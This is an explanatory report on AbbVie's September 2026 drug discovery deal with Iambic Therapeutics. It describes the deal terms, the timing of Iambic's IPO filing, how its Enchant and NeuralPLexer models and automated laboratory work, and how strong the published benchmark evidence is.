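# Iambic Therapeutics' drug discovery collaboration with AbbVie

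## The agreement and the two companies

On 21 September 2026 the American drugmaker AbbVie and Iambic Therapeutics, a San Diego company that designs drugs with artificial intelligence, announced a collaboration to discover new small-molecule drugs. Chemists synthesize these drugs, many of which are small enough to work as pills and enter cells. The multi-year collaboration covers immunology, neuroscience and oncology. AbbVie pays Iambic an upfront sum, more if the research succeeds, and a share of sales if a drug reaches the market. The companies did not disclose the amounts, according to pharmaphorum's *Iambic files IPO after signing up AbbVie as new partner* (2026).

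The joint work will use version 3 of Enchant, Iambic's AI model that predicts how a molecule will behave in laboratory tests, in animals and in people. Iambic launched that version and filed for a stock market listing on the day of the announcement. The listing raised $150 million in October.

### Iambic

Two theoretical chemists, Tom Miller and Fred Manby, founded Iambic in 2019. Miller is chief executive and Manby is chief technology officer, according to the company. Iambic, formerly known as Entos, announced a $100 million funding round and a collaboration with the chipmaker Nvidia in 2023 (Iambic, 2023). It announced a further round of more than $100 million in November 2025 (Iambic, 2025). Private investors had put in a total of $462 million by the time the company went public, according to Wu (2026) in *Iambic, an AI drug discovery specialist, banks $150M in an IPO*. Its backers include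 Nvidia and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, according to Robinson (2026) in *AbbVie and Iambic*.

Iambic runs its own drug programmes as well as working for partners. A programme is the work on drugs against one biological target, from first designs to approval or abandonment. Iambic's most advanced programme has produced IAM1363, a pill that blocks HER2, a protein that drives the growth of some breast cancers and other tumours. Other HER2 drugs of this type tend to also block a related protein, EGFR, which can make them more toxic. Iambic designed IAM1363 to leave EGFR largely alone and to reach tumours in the brain. The first patient received it in March 2024, according to The Pharma Letter's company profile, *Iambic Therapeutics*. In September 2026 the drug was still in phase 1, the earliest stage of human testing. Iambic hopes to start a registrational trial in 2027, the results of which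 could support an approval.

Iambic has two more cancer drugs at an earlier stage. IAM217 acts on KIF18A, a protein that some cancer cells need in order to divide, and is intended for breast and ovarian cancers. IAM-C1 blocks CDK2 and CDK4, two enzymes that drive cell division. pharmaphorum reported that Iambic expected to apply before the end of 2026 for permission to test both drugs in people.

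Iambic has taken a drug of its own into patients in only one of AbbVie's three fields. The Pharma Letter lists one early Iambic programme in neurology, against an undisclosed target, and none in immunology. Iambic's partnerships cover a wider range. The Japanese drugmaker Takeda signed a deal in February 2026 that began with oncology and with gastrointestinal and inflammatory disease, and Bayer followed in June. Lundbeck, another partner, is a Danish specialist in brain disorders. The other partners are Revolution Medicines and Jazz Pharmaceuticals, though Jazz's agreement is to test IAM1363 in combination with a Jazz drug rather than to have Iambic design molecules.

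### AbbVie

AbbVie, based in North Chicago, Illinois, is one of the world's largest drug companies, with revenue of about $56 billion in 2024. It separated from Abbott Laboratories in 2013 and for years depended largely on Humira, an injected antibody for rheumatoid arthritis and other immune diseases that was long the world's best-selling drug. Cheaper copies reached the US market in 2023, and AbbVie's growth since then has come mainly from two newer immunology drugs, Skyrizi and Rinvoq. Skyrizi is an antibody, but Rinvoq is a small molecule. AbbVie also sells small molecules in the other two fields: Vraylar for psychiatric illness and Venclexta for blood cancers. So it already has plenty of chemists who know how to make this kind of drug.

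AbbVie (2024) named immunology, oncology, neuroscience and eye care as its key therapeutic areas, alongside a portfolio of aesthetic products. The Iambic deal covers all of these therapeutic areas except eye care.

AbbVie buys a great deal of outside science. In June 2026 it agreed to pay nearly $11 billion for Apogee, which develops long-acting drugs for immune disease. Fidler (2026) called this AbbVie's largest deal in more than half a decade in *AbbVie to acquire Apogee, staking nearly $11B on long-acting autoimmune drugs*. The price is over twenty times all the private money Iambic had raised. AbbVie also makes frequent smaller research deals. It announced a collaboration with ADARx Pharmaceuticals (AbbVie, 2025) on drugs made of short RNA strands, which reduce the production of chosen proteins, in the same three fields that the Iambic deal covers. AbbVie has other AI suppliers too. In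 the same month as the Iambic announcement, dpa-AFX's *AbbVie Partners With Valkai To Advance AI-powered Clinical Research* (2026) reported a partnership for clinical research rather than for designing molecules.

AbbVie had shown interest in Iambic's kind of work before the agreement. Its venture-capital arm lists small molecules and AI-driven drug design among the technologies it looks for. In neuroscience, it also lists methods for getting drugs past the blood-brain barrier, the layer of cells that keeps most substances in the bloodstream out of the brain. Iambic's lead drug crosses that barrier, but no AbbVie executive mentioned this, so it is unclear whether it mattered to the company.

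### From a target to an approved drug

A programme starts with a target, usually a protein whose activity contributes to a disease. Chemists look for molecules that bind to it, even weakly, and then spend most of their time altering the best ones. A useful drug has to bind tightly to its target but not to similar proteins. It also has to dissolve, last long enough in the body, and reach the right tissue without being toxic. A change that improves one of these properties often worsens another, so the team works in rounds. It designs a batch of molecules, synthesises them, measures their properties and uses the results to design the next batch. The whole stage commonly takes three to five years. It ends when the team selects one compound, the drug candidate, for the safety studies that precede human trials.

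Those studies, in cells and animals, take another year or two. The company then asks a regulator for permission to test the drug in people. Phase 1 trials establish a safe dose in a few dozen volunteers or patients, typically over about a year, though cancer trials often run longer. Phase 2 gives the first real indication of whether the drug works, usually in a few hundred patients over about two years. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients over two to four years. The regulator's review takes roughly another year. Pharma Focus Europe's *Bayer Partners with Iambic to Accelerate AI-Driven Drug Discovery* (2026) repeats an estimate that the whole path takes 10 to 15 years and costs about $2.6 billion per drug. Much of that cost comes from failures, since about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval.

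The AbbVie deal concerns the first stage, from a target to a drug candidate. The executives describe designing and choosing molecules, although Robinson says the deal's purpose is to speed up "discovery and development" and Enchant also makes predictions about human trials. The later stages matter to Iambic mainly because AbbVie's further payments depend on them.

This means the deal will take a long time to judge. If a programme began at the end of 2026 and followed the usual timetable, the resulting drug could reach patients between about 2036 and 2041. A drug candidate could appear much sooner. EvolveImmune Therapeutics began working with AbbVie in October 2024 and had a candidate against solid tumours by April 2026, a year and a half later, which triggered an $18 million payment, BioWorld reported. However, EvolveImmune makes antibody-based drugs, and a partner that already has molecules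 when it signs has a head start, so this is only a rough guide to how quickly AbbVie and Iambic might produce a candidate.

### The events of 21 September 2026

Iambic filed to go public after the AbbVie announcement and the launch of Enchant version 3. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Iambic Therapeutics (IAM) files S-1 to bring AI drug discovery public* (2026) recorded the filing at 4:26 p.m. New York time, 26 minutes after the stock market's regular close. pharmaphorum also places the filing "shortly after" the other two events.

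An S-1 is the registration document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Iambic's S-1 named the banks that would run the sale but did not set a price or an amount. The company earmarked part of the proceeds for its three cancer drugs, so new shareholders would be paying for Iambic's own programmes as well as its partnerships.

The three pieces of news are unlikely to have come out on the same day by coincidence. Iambic chose when to launch its model and when to file, and a joint announcement needs the consent of both partners. Investors who opened the S-1 that evening would have found a company with a new model and a very large new customer. Miller said the deal "reinforces Iambic's position as a leader among AI-driven drug discovery platform companies", a statement more useful to investors than to pharmaceutical chemists.

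Iambic could have scheduled its filing around a deal it knew was coming, so the timing is not grounds for inferring that AbbVie signed to help the listing. Agreements of this sort usually take months to negotiate and aren't always announced on the day they are signed, and AbbVie has no obvious interest in another company's share price.

The timing affects how much can be learned about the technology from AbbVie's choice. Iambic released version 3 on the day the deal became public, so outsiders had no chance to test it beforehand. AbbVie may well have tested it privately on molecules whose properties it already knew, as a sensible buyer would, and a good result would be real evidence. But the AbbVie executives who explained the deal did not mention any such test.

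### The reasons the companies gave

Nicholas Donoghoe, AbbVie's chief business and strategy officer, said he expects AI to be "a powerful catalyst for scientific innovation" across the company and wants its teams to have purpose-built tools. Jonathon Sedgwick, who heads discovery research at AbbVie, said that combining Iambic's platform with the experience of AbbVie's scientists can help them "make more precise decisions about the molecules we pursue". He said the goal is to design better molecules more efficiently and improve the probability of success.

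Sedgwick expressed hope for faster discovery and a higher rate of success. Greater speed would show up within a few years as fewer rounds of synthesis or less time to reach a candidate. A higher success rate would be worth far more, since most of the money in drug development goes into drugs that fail. It would also be much harder to demonstrate, because a company would need many candidates and most of a decade of trials to tell a real improvement from luck. Neither executive gave a figure for either.

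Miller promised "first-in-class and best-in-class potential". A first-in-class drug is the first to treat disease by a particular mechanism, and a best-in-class drug improves on others that use the same mechanism. Most drug companies say they want both, so the phrase gives little indication of what AbbVie and Iambic will work on. His term "molecular superintelligence platform" is a brand name for Enchant together with NeuralPLexer, Iambic's AI model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein with a drug molecule bound to it. AbbVie credited Enchant version 3 with "industry-leading prediction accuracy", again without giving a figure.

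The two sides also describe the working arrangement slightly differently. Donoghoe describes equipping AbbVie's teams, which sounds like AbbVie chemists using Iambic's software themselves. Miller says the companies will apply the platform together, which suggests joint projects, perhaps with Iambic's automated laboratories making and testing the molecules. The deal could include both, as Iambic's deal with Takeda does. Iambic (2026) said in February that it would work on joint programmes with Takeda and also give it access to NeuralPLexer for its wider research.

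### Terms missing from the announcement

According to pharmaphorum, the announcement named no targets. This is normal, because naming them would show competitors where to look, but it keeps outsiders from judging how hard the task is. The difficulty depends partly on whether the goal is a better drug against a protein that chemists have studied for thirty years or the first drug against a protein that nobody has managed to block.

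The companies also did not give the number of programmes, which strongly affects the chance of an approved drug. Suppose each candidate that enters human trials has a one-in-ten chance of approval, independently of the rest. With three candidates, the chance of at least one approved drug is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. With ten, it is about 65 percent. The term "multi-year" is also vague, since it could mean two years or eight.

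The companies also have not announced whether the agreement is exclusive. AbbVie cannot have exclusive rights to all of Iambic's oncology work, because Takeda's agreement covers oncology too and Iambic is developing three cancer drugs of its own. Iambic has probably agreed not to work on AbbVie's chosen proteins for anyone else, which is the usual arrangement in the industry.

The announcement also did not specify who would run the trials, but the payment terms strongly suggest that AbbVie would. Iambic is to receive royalties on net sales, which implies that AbbVie would sell the drug, and the seller normally pays for the trials and decides whether to continue them. If so, Iambic's work would end at or near the drug candidate stage, and AbbVie could drop a molecule for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as a change of strategy or a rival's success. Some agreements let the smaller company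 share the costs and profits of later development, and the 21 September announcement does not rule that out.

Both companies have disclosed more about other deals. The Takeda announcement gave a figure for the payments Iambic could earn. *AbbVie busts a move with Disco in $2.5B dance* (Gibney, 2026) reports that two months after the Iambic deal, AbbVie offered up to $2.5 billion in a collaboration with Disco Pharmaceuticals on antibodies that bind two cancer targets at once. The S-1 is a good place to look for the terms missing here, because US rules require a company to disclose contracts that are material to its business, and often to attach copies. The company may black out details that would help competitors and that investors do not need.

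## The AI models and laboratory work Iambic brings

Iambic's models predict how a molecule will behave before anyone has made it. Chemists can sketch far more molecules than they can synthesise, and most of them would fail. Correctly predicting that a molecule will fail saves a team the time and money of making and testing it in the laboratory.

### Many properties at once

A drug needs potency, meaning that it acts on its target at a low concentration. Chemists often measure this as the IC50, the concentration that cuts the target's activity by half. The drug also needs selectivity, meaning that it has little effect on similar proteins. A pill has to dissolve in the gut and pass through the gut wall. The liver then starts to break the drug down, and if it does so too quickly, the drug wears off between doses. Toxicity can come from the molecule itself, from its breakdown products or from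 its effect on other proteins, such as a channel that keeps the heartbeat regular. A neuroscience drug usually has to enter the brain too, but the blood-brain barrier contains pumps that push many drugs back into the blood.

These requirements often conflict. Suppose a molecule has an IC50 of 100 nanomolar, and a daily pill keeps its concentration around the target at 200 nanomolar, twice the IC50. A chemist adds an oily group to fill an empty, water-repelling hollow in the protein. The new molecule is five times as potent, so its IC50 falls to 20 nanomolar. But liver enzymes tend to attack oily molecules more readily, and suppose they clear this one ten times as fast. The same pill then gives a concentration of only 20 nanomolar, equal to the IC50. Patients would need double the dose of the more potent molecule to get the same effect. The numbers are invented, but chemists often face this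 trade-off.

The chemist could try to repair the damage by adding a polar group, which attracts water. This often slows the liver's breakdown of the molecule and helps the molecule dissolve. But it also tends to make the molecule worse at crossing the blood-brain barrier, so the same change may work for an immunology drug and ruin a neuroscience one.

If half of all designs passed on each of six independent properties, only one in 64 (½⁶) would pass on all six. Trade-offs between the properties often make the real odds worse.

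Robinson notes that scientists often assess these properties one by one. Iambic says its platform optimises them together. Chemists have used scores that combine several properties for many years, but the quality of such a score depends on the accuracy of the numbers that go into it, and for a molecule that does not exist yet, those numbers are all predictions. Iambic is therefore mainly offering better predictions. Its lead drug, IAM1363, had to balance potency, selectivity and entry into the brain.

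### How Enchant works

Enchant is a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots. A transformer takes in a sequence of small units called tokens and calculates how each one relates to the others. In a chatbot, the tokens are mostly pieces of words. *Scaling Multi-Modal and Multi-Task Transformers for Small Molecule Drug Discovery*, which describes version 2, lists Enchant's inputs as molecular graphs (the atoms of a molecule and the bonds between them), protein sequences, laboratory measurements and ordinary text. Software turns all of these into tokens so that a single network can process them. One sequence might contain a molecule's atoms and bonds, the name of a solubility test and the result.

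The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns general patterns from a very large and varied collection of data. Springer Nature Communities' *Introducing MolE* describes a simple form of this in a different chemistry model. The software hides an atom, and the model predicts the atoms within two bonds of it. After each attempt, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the next prediction a little better. MolE's pretraining used about 842 million molecules and required no laboratory measurements, because each molecule's structure supplies the right answer. MolE then trained on about 456,000 molecules with known properties.

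The second stage, fine-tuning, adapts the pretrained model to particular measurements. A drug programme may have results for only a few dozen molecules in its most important test. A network with billions of parameters could memorise so few results without learning anything that helps predict results for new molecules. Enchant's developers use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which generally means training a small number of parameters and leaving most of the network unchanged. The model keeps the chemistry it learned in pretraining and needs to learn only what is specific to the new test.

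Data are scarcest for humans because cost and ethics limit human trials to a tiny number of molecules, while a laboratory can test thousands. Iambic's *Enchant whitepaper* (2024) calls this gap the "data wall" and describes an attempt to get past it. Iambic trained its Enchant model to predict how long drugs last in the human body, using human results for only a few molecules. As it added data from laboratory tests, mice and larger animals, the model's predictions improved for drugs it had not seen. This makes sense biologically, since human liver cells in a dish have much the same enzymes as those in a patient, so a molecule that disappears quickly from the dish will often disappear quickly from the patient.

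The finished model can predict how strongly a molecule blocks a protein, how well it dissolves, how easily it passes through a layer of cells, how much of it sticks to proteins in the blood and how fast the liver breaks it down. One of the tests in Iambic's *Enchant v2* (2025) measures how strongly cells pump a molecule back out. The test is useful for neuroscience because the cells carry one of the pumps found in the blood-brain barrier.

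Enchant version 2 also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. If these estimates are well calibrated, then of 100 molecules given a 30 percent chance of passing a test, about 30 will pass. A team can then tell a safe choice from a risky one, and may choose to make an uncertain molecule because the result would be informative.

The model can make predictions for a new test before any fine-tuning. Iambic reported that version 2's predictions for a breast cancer cell test were somewhat useful even though it had been given results for only 12 other molecules. This would help at the start of a programme, when there is very little training data.

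### What changed in version 3

*Multi-Modal and Multi-Task Transformer for Small Molecule Drug Discovery* (Sirumalla, Farina and colleagues, 2024) described an early version of the model, which had 1 billion parameters and was trained on 2.25 trillion tokens covering 15 kinds of data. Version 2 followed in May 2025 and was more than ten times larger.

Version 3 has 41 billion parameters and was trained on 4.5 trillion tokens, according to Robinson. It covers more than 6,000 molecular properties and 16 kinds of data. These include text, laboratory tests, molecular and protein structures, images, clinical trials, pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs, distributes and eliminates a drug), biologics such as antibodies, and "multi-omics" (large-scale measurements of genes, proteins and other molecules in cells).

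The model now has about 41 times as many parameters as the early version, while the number of training tokens has only doubled. The computing needed to train a transformer is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so it has increased about 82-fold if the network uses all of its parameters for every token. Lambda, which rents out AI computers, announced that it would supply a cluster of Nvidia's B200 chips to train the next generation of Enchant.

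A larger model can find subtler patterns in the same data, but it cannot recover information that nobody has measured. If only thirty molecules have ever gone through a certain safety test, more parameters will help only as far as data from other tests help predict the result. The 6,000 properties are probably counted by test, so solubility in water and solubility in gut fluid would be two properties, and some of the 6,000 must have far more data than others.

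Pharmaphorum reports that Iambic calls version 3 an "architectural leap", which implies that the network's design changed as well as its size. The figures the company gave to the press describe size and coverage and do not show which changes matter most to a chemist.

### Where Enchant can fail

The same molecule can give different results in different laboratories. *MolFM-Lite* (2026) points out that the type of test, the cells and the temperature all affect a measurement, and that a model without this information cannot work reliably across different conditions. Enchant accepts text and test data along with the molecule, so it can at least take in a description of the conditions, though old results often lack one. This would matter to AbbVie, whose laboratories have their own ways of running each test.

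Scarce data also remain a problem, even for pretrained models. *KERMT*, a paper on another pretrained model, reports better predictions of absorption, breakdown and toxicity for properties with at least 2,000 training measurements. Few programmes have that many measurements of their own. Iambic says Enchant does well with far fewer, and Enchant uses a much broader mix of data than KERMT, so both findings could be right. But the KERMT results are a reason to check Enchant separately on each property rather than assume that success with one carries over to the rest.

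Molecules unlike any in the training data are harder still to predict, and a programme against a protein that nobody has managed to block may need them. Rare side effects are also hard to predict because data on them are scarce. One that affects 1 in 5,000 patients may not appear in early human trials, let alone in a laboratory test. Enchant also cannot help a programme with the wrong target, because even a perfect molecule will fail if blocking the protein does nothing for the disease.

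Small error rates matter more when a model screens large numbers of designs. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 designs are good, and the model accepts 90 of them but also accepts 5 percent of the bad ones. That adds 495 bad designs, so only about 15 percent of its selection will be good. This is far better than the 1 percent chemists would get by choosing at random, but most of the selected molecules would still fail, which is why Iambic needs a laboratory as well as a model.

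### How NeuralPLexer works

NeuralPLexer predicts the kind of structure that chemists use to see which parts of a drug molecule touch the protein, where there is room for an extra group and where one would collide with something. Chemists have traditionally obtained these structures by experiment, for example by growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them. This can take months, and some proteins never form usable crystals.

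The original version came from researchers at the California Institute of Technology, Nvidia and Entos, now Iambic. *State-specific protein-ligand complex structure prediction with a multi-scale deep generative model* (Qiao, Nie and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with two main inputs. The first is the protein's sequence of amino acids, which link into a chain that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The second is the graph of the small molecule, including its handedness, since a drug's mirror image can behave quite differently in the body. The model also uses information from a language model trained on protein sequences and from structures predicted by AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model.

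The original NeuralPLexer first predicts a contact map, a table of which parts of the protein and the molecule are likely to be close together. It then places the atoms at random and moves them step by step towards a realistic arrangement, using the contact map as a guide. Many AI image generators also use this method, called diffusion, starting from random noise and gradually removing it. NeuralPLexer outputs a position for every atom except the hydrogens and a confidence score for each part of the structure.

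Because the process starts from random positions, running it again can predict a different structure. This is useful because proteins move, and some change shape so much when a drug binds that a picture of the empty protein can mislead a chemist. Qiao and colleagues tested the model on a protein with large parts that shift when a small molecule attaches. They ran it with and without the molecule and compared the predictions with experimental structures of both forms. A model that captures such movements may also reveal cryptic pockets, which are hollows that open only when something binds there.

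The third version, which Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *NeuralPLexer3*, introduced, replaces diffusion with a method called flow matching. The network learns a velocity for every atom, meaning the direction and speed at which it should travel to reach its place in the finished structure. The software then moves the atoms in short steps:

new position = old position + (length of step × velocity)

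During training, the researchers scramble known structures to varying degrees. The network learns to undo the scrambling by minimising the squared difference between its output and the correct answer. In practice, NeuralPLexer3 predicts the atoms' final positions, and the software calculates the velocities from them.

NeuralPLexer3 also starts from a better arrangement of atoms. Before the first step, a simple physical model pulls the atoms into a loose ball in which linked atoms already lie near one another. Their paths are then shorter and straighter, so 40 steps are enough. A prediction takes about 30 seconds on one graphics chip. Earlier models sometimes produced structures that looked plausible but were physically impossible, such as those with overlapping atoms or a drug molecule of the wrong handedness, and the developers wanted to avoid these errors.

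A predicted structure shows where a molecule sits, but a molecule can fit neatly and still bind weakly. The structure also gives no direct information about the liver, the gut or most kinds of toxicity, so Iambic also needs Enchant. NeuralPLexer3 is less accurate when the binding site or drug molecule differs a lot from its training examples, and Enchant has a similar weakness with unfamiliar chemistry.

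Competing models have also improved since the NeuralPLexer3 paper came out in December 2024. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, reported more than twice the accuracy of AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test. AlphaFold 3 was the main model the NeuralPLexer3 paper used for comparison. Iambic may well have a newer version of NeuralPLexer by now, but the press accounts of the AbbVie deal give a version number only for Enchant.

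### One week in the laboratory

Chemists call one round of designing, making and testing molecules a design-make-test cycle. Iambic says it goes from new designs to new biological data every week. This process could be used, for example, to develop a pill that blocks an enzyme in the brain.

The team begins with a target profile, a list of what the drug has to achieve. For example, the drug might need an IC50 below 10 nanomolar, an effect at least 100 times weaker on the most similar enzyme, and a half-life long enough for one pill a day, with very little of it pumped out of the brain. Iambic tests alternative profiles in parallel, which makes sense because nobody knows at the outset which compromise will be best.

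The team then produces perhaps 10,000 designs on a computer. At 30 seconds each, NeuralPLexer3 would need about 83 hours on one graphics chip to predict how all of them bind, or less than an hour on a hundred chips. Chemists can discard the designs that do not fit. Enchant predicts the other properties of the rest, and the team picks a batch to make. A sensible batch would include some molecules that are likely to meet the profile and some whose results would improve the model the most. The team also has to check that its machines can make the molecules by the end of the week, which rules out a design that needs fifteen difficult reactions.

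Iambic's automated laboratory makes thousands of different compounds a week in very small amounts. It then runs biochemical tests to see whether a molecule blocks the isolated protein, metabolic tests to see how quickly it breaks down, and cellular tests to see whether it gets into living cells and still works there. Automated software passes the results back to the models, which Iambic retrains every week. If a batch shows that one type of ring makes the molecules break down quickly, the next set of predictions should reflect that.

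Conventional teams often need a month or more for each round. A weekly cycle would allow around 50 rounds a year instead of 12 or fewer, and each would start from better information than the last. But a project does not speed up by the same factor, because some essential experiments take longer than a week.

Animal studies are the clearest example. Iambic describes its synthesis as "nanoscale". If that means about 100 nanomoles of each compound, a batch of a typical drug molecule would weigh roughly 50 micrograms. A single mouse dose at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight takes about 250 micrograms. Chemists would have to make more of a promising compound before testing it in animals, and the study itself would take further time.

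The quick tests can also be misleading. In one of Iambic's programmes, the speed at which liver cells broke down the molecules did not match what happened in rats. A weekly cycle that relied on that test alone would have improved the molecules' test results without making them perform better in rats. Iambic fine-tuned Enchant on a small set of animal results and the more plentiful laboratory data, and reported that it then predicted the animal results better than the liver-cell test did.

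### Where AbbVie's chemists could use the predictions

AbbVie has its own laboratories and experienced chemists, so it would gain most from Enchant when those chemists have to choose between molecules. Early in a programme, screening a large chemical library may produce several hundred molecules that bind weakly to the target. Chemists can pursue only a few families of them, and the choice shapes the next two or three years. They could use Enchant to identify families that have good potency but are likely to cause liver or heart problems.

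The most frequent use would probably be ranking designs before synthesis. A chemist might have forty ideas for the next batch and the capacity to make ten. Even a moderately accurate ranking would help, because chemists make this decision often.

Predictions could also help to decide which molecules to test in animals, where each study is slow and costly, and later which one becomes the drug candidate. A forecast of how long the drug will last in people would be especially valuable when choosing the candidate, since it affects the dose and whether patients take the pill once or twice a day. Because a mistake at this stage is expensive, AbbVie would surely still run the usual experiments and treat the forecast as one more piece of evidence.

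Priorities differ between the deal's three fields. Immunology patients may take a pill for decades, so selectivity and long-term safety are especially important. AbbVie's Rinvoq blocks JAK1, one of four closely related enzymes, and much of the difficulty in designing such a drug is to avoid blocking the other three. In neuroscience, pumps in the blood-brain barrier keep many otherwise good molecules out of the brain. Cancer drugs can often have worse side effects and still be worth taking, but tumours mutate, so a team may want a molecule that also works on altered forms of its target.

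### The likely division of work

According to the announcement, the collaboration pairs Enchant version 3 with AbbVie's scientists. Robinson says the technology should complement AbbVie's discovery teams and not operate independently of them. People at AbbVie will therefore see the predictions and decide what to do with them. Most other practical details have to be inferred.

The collaboration very probably involves NeuralPLexer, since it is part of the platform that Miller said the companies would apply, and it would be odd to design molecules against a protein without looking at how they bind. AbbVie can get structures in other ways, including its own experiments, so NeuralPLexer may matter less to AbbVie than Enchant does.

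The role of Iambic's laboratory is much less certain. pharmaphorum describes the platform as a closed loop of AI and automated laboratories, which would mean AbbVie gets both. Robinson describes the platform in the deal as a combination of the two models, which are only software. The payments are weak evidence. Iambic's announcement of the Takeda deal listed payments for research costs, which suggests that its own staff do a good part of that work. Press accounts of the AbbVie deal mention no such payments, although the upfront sum could cover the same costs. Using Iambic's laboratory would also make practical sense, at least at the start, because Enchant improves through weekly feedback and Iambic already has the machines and software to provide it.

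AbbVie's data could matter more than either company's laboratory. A company of its size has decades of measurements, including many unpublished ones on molecules that failed. Those are valuable for training because a model trained mostly on successes has little chance to learn what goes wrong. Another partner, Revolution Medicines, already gives Iambic access to proprietary data, as Iambic announced in 2025.

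Some data sharing is hard to avoid. If AbbVie tests a jointly designed molecule, the result has to go back into the model for its next predictions to improve. Opening AbbVie's historical archive would be a much bigger step. AbbVie might hesitate to improve a model that Takeda and Bayer could also benefit from, and it would want to protect the structures of molecules it has not yet patented. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is one way to address these concerns. Iambic could train a small set of extra parameters on AbbVie's data, reserve them for AbbVie and leave the shared model unchanged. The companies could also run the whole system on AbbVie's computers, so that the data never left AbbVie.

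## Evidence that the platform finds better drugs

AbbVie hopes that Iambic's platform will help it design better molecules with less work and get more of them through trials. Iambic has published a lot about how well its models predict the properties of molecules, but much less about how the resulting drugs fare in patients. According to Wu, Iambic claimed in regulatory filings that its approach could "disrupt legacy drug discovery paradigms". Manby was more cautious when Iambic (2025) announced version 2 of Enchant, saying that better predictions "may begin to address" the low success rate of clinical trials.

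### Benchmark scores

To test a model like Enchant, developers hold back some molecules whose properties they know and compare the model's predictions with the measurements. They often report a correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship. For yes-or-no questions, they often use the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random "yes" molecule above a random "no" molecule. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For protein structures, they count how often the model places the drug molecule within 2 angstroms of its true position, which is slightly more than the length of a typical chemical bond.

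Iambic ran all the tests in this table itself. TxGemma is a drug discovery model from Google DeepMind.

| Test | Score | Iambic's model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long drugs last in people (Obach dataset) | Rank correlation | Enchant: 0.74 | Best earlier model: 0.58 |
| Potency against kinases, a large family of enzymes (Kinase200) | Median correlation | Enchant version 2: 0.69 | TxGemma: 0.55 |
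| Fast or slow clearance from rats, website version | AUC | Enchant version 2: 0.70 | Liver-cell test: 0.35 |
| Fast or slow clearance from rats, conference version | AUC | Enchant version 2: 0.74 | Estimate from laboratory test: 0.51 |
| Protein-drug structures (PoseBusters) | Accurate and physically possible | NeuralPLexer3: about 78% | AlphaFold 3: 73% |

The first result comes from Iambic's 2024 white paper, in which Enchant's predictions of how long drugs last had a correlation of 0.74 with the measured values. If the data roughly follow a bell curve, Enchant can pick the longer-lasting of two random drugs about 77 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for the best earlier model. That is a useful gain, but Enchant would still be wrong in almost a quarter of such comparisons.

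Enchant's performance with little data is more impressive. With human results for only about 25 drugs, it outperformed earlier models trained on the whole dataset, according to Iambic's 2025 post on version 2. Having so little data is closer to the conditions AbbVie's chemists would face. However, the same post gives a score of 0.74 with full data, the same as in 2024. Either the larger model did no better on this test or Iambic reused the old figure.

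For the rat data, the liver-cell test's AUC of 0.35 is worse than guessing, which means the test tended to rank the molecules in the wrong order. A chemist who noticed this could have reversed the ranking and scored 0.65, not far below Enchant's 0.70. *Scaling Multi-Modal and Multi-Task Transformers for Small Molecule Drug Discovery* gives the test an AUC of 0.51, about the same as guessing. The two versions of the comparison may have used different molecules or different ways of extrapolating from the laboratory data.

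In both versions, Enchant beat a test that wasn't working, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform in programmes where the usual test works well. Iambic acknowledged this when it announced that Enchant was better than laboratory experiments "in some cases". But chemists most need another source of information when the usual test fails.

Another weakness is the choice of TxGemma as the comparison model. Enchant version 2 outperformed it on every property in a public set of measurements from the drugmaker Biogen, and on kinases. Iambic made the comparison reasonably fair by training both models on the same molecules and following Google DeepMind's published instructions for TxGemma. But a company like AbbVie probably already has specialised models trained on its own data, and Enchant is worth paying for only if it outperforms those.

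### Memorised answers

A model can also score well because its training data contained molecules closely related to those in the test. Mahale (2026) reports in *This Week In Cheminformatics* that Boltz-2, a model that predicts how tightly molecules bind to proteins, beat older docking programs on a new benchmark. But a very simple model beat Boltz-2 by finding the most similar molecule in the same public data and relying on its known result. This suggests that a model could do well on the benchmark largely by memorizing known results.

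Enchant's training data come from dozens of sources, so its scores on public benchmarks carry the same risk. Iambic's best answer is that it also tested Enchant on the company's own measurements, which public databases are unlikely to contain. In the examples Iambic showed, version 2 beat version 1 and TxGemma. These included predicting how strongly molecules block CDK4, one of the targets of Iambic's drug IAM-C1. However, molecules from one programme often resemble each other, so predicting one from the rest can still be fairly easy. A stricter test would train the model on a programme's early molecules and check its predictions for the later ones.

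### Larger models

Iambic says that Enchant improves predictably as it gets larger. The company trained models of several sizes and plotted each model's combined score across many kinds of prediction against the computing used for it. Scores rose steadily with computing, and Iambic concluded that it could make further gains "through model scale alone".

Version 3 is a test of that claim, but pharmaphorum and other outlets that covered its launch reported its size and not its scores. The trend makes an improvement likely but does not show how large it is for any single property, because a combined score can rise while the predictions that matter most to one programme stay the same.

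Some evidence also suggests that size isn't the main constraint. In *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026) argue that a shortage of data increasingly limits scientific models. Models trained with their method, which makes many passes over the same data, matched chemistry models trained on up to 56 times as many different molecules. If the method works more widely, competitors could catch up with Enchant without collecting as much data. Iambic's strongest advantage might then be its laboratory, which supplies new measurements every week.

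General-purpose AI has also improved quickly since Iambic chose to compare Enchant with TxGemma in 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced a 99-case benchmark that includes choosing which compounds to test next. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5 percent of the available credit, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Leads MedChemBench With 84.5% Score* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, scored below 60 percent. These scores are not comparable with Enchant's because the tasks differ, but a buyer in late 2026 would want to see Enchant tested against models like these.

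### NeuralPLexer's accuracy

The PoseBusters benchmark contains 308 structures of proteins with small molecules attached. NeuralPLexer3 and AlphaFold 3 score almost the same, 80.2 and 80.5 percent, when predictions are judged only by the distance between the molecule's predicted and actual positions. NeuralPLexer3 moves ahead only when Qiao and colleagues also require the predicted structure to be physically possible. That lead could be due to chance, because the margin of error around NeuralPLexer3's score runs from about 72 to 81 percent, which includes AlphaFold 3's 73 percent.

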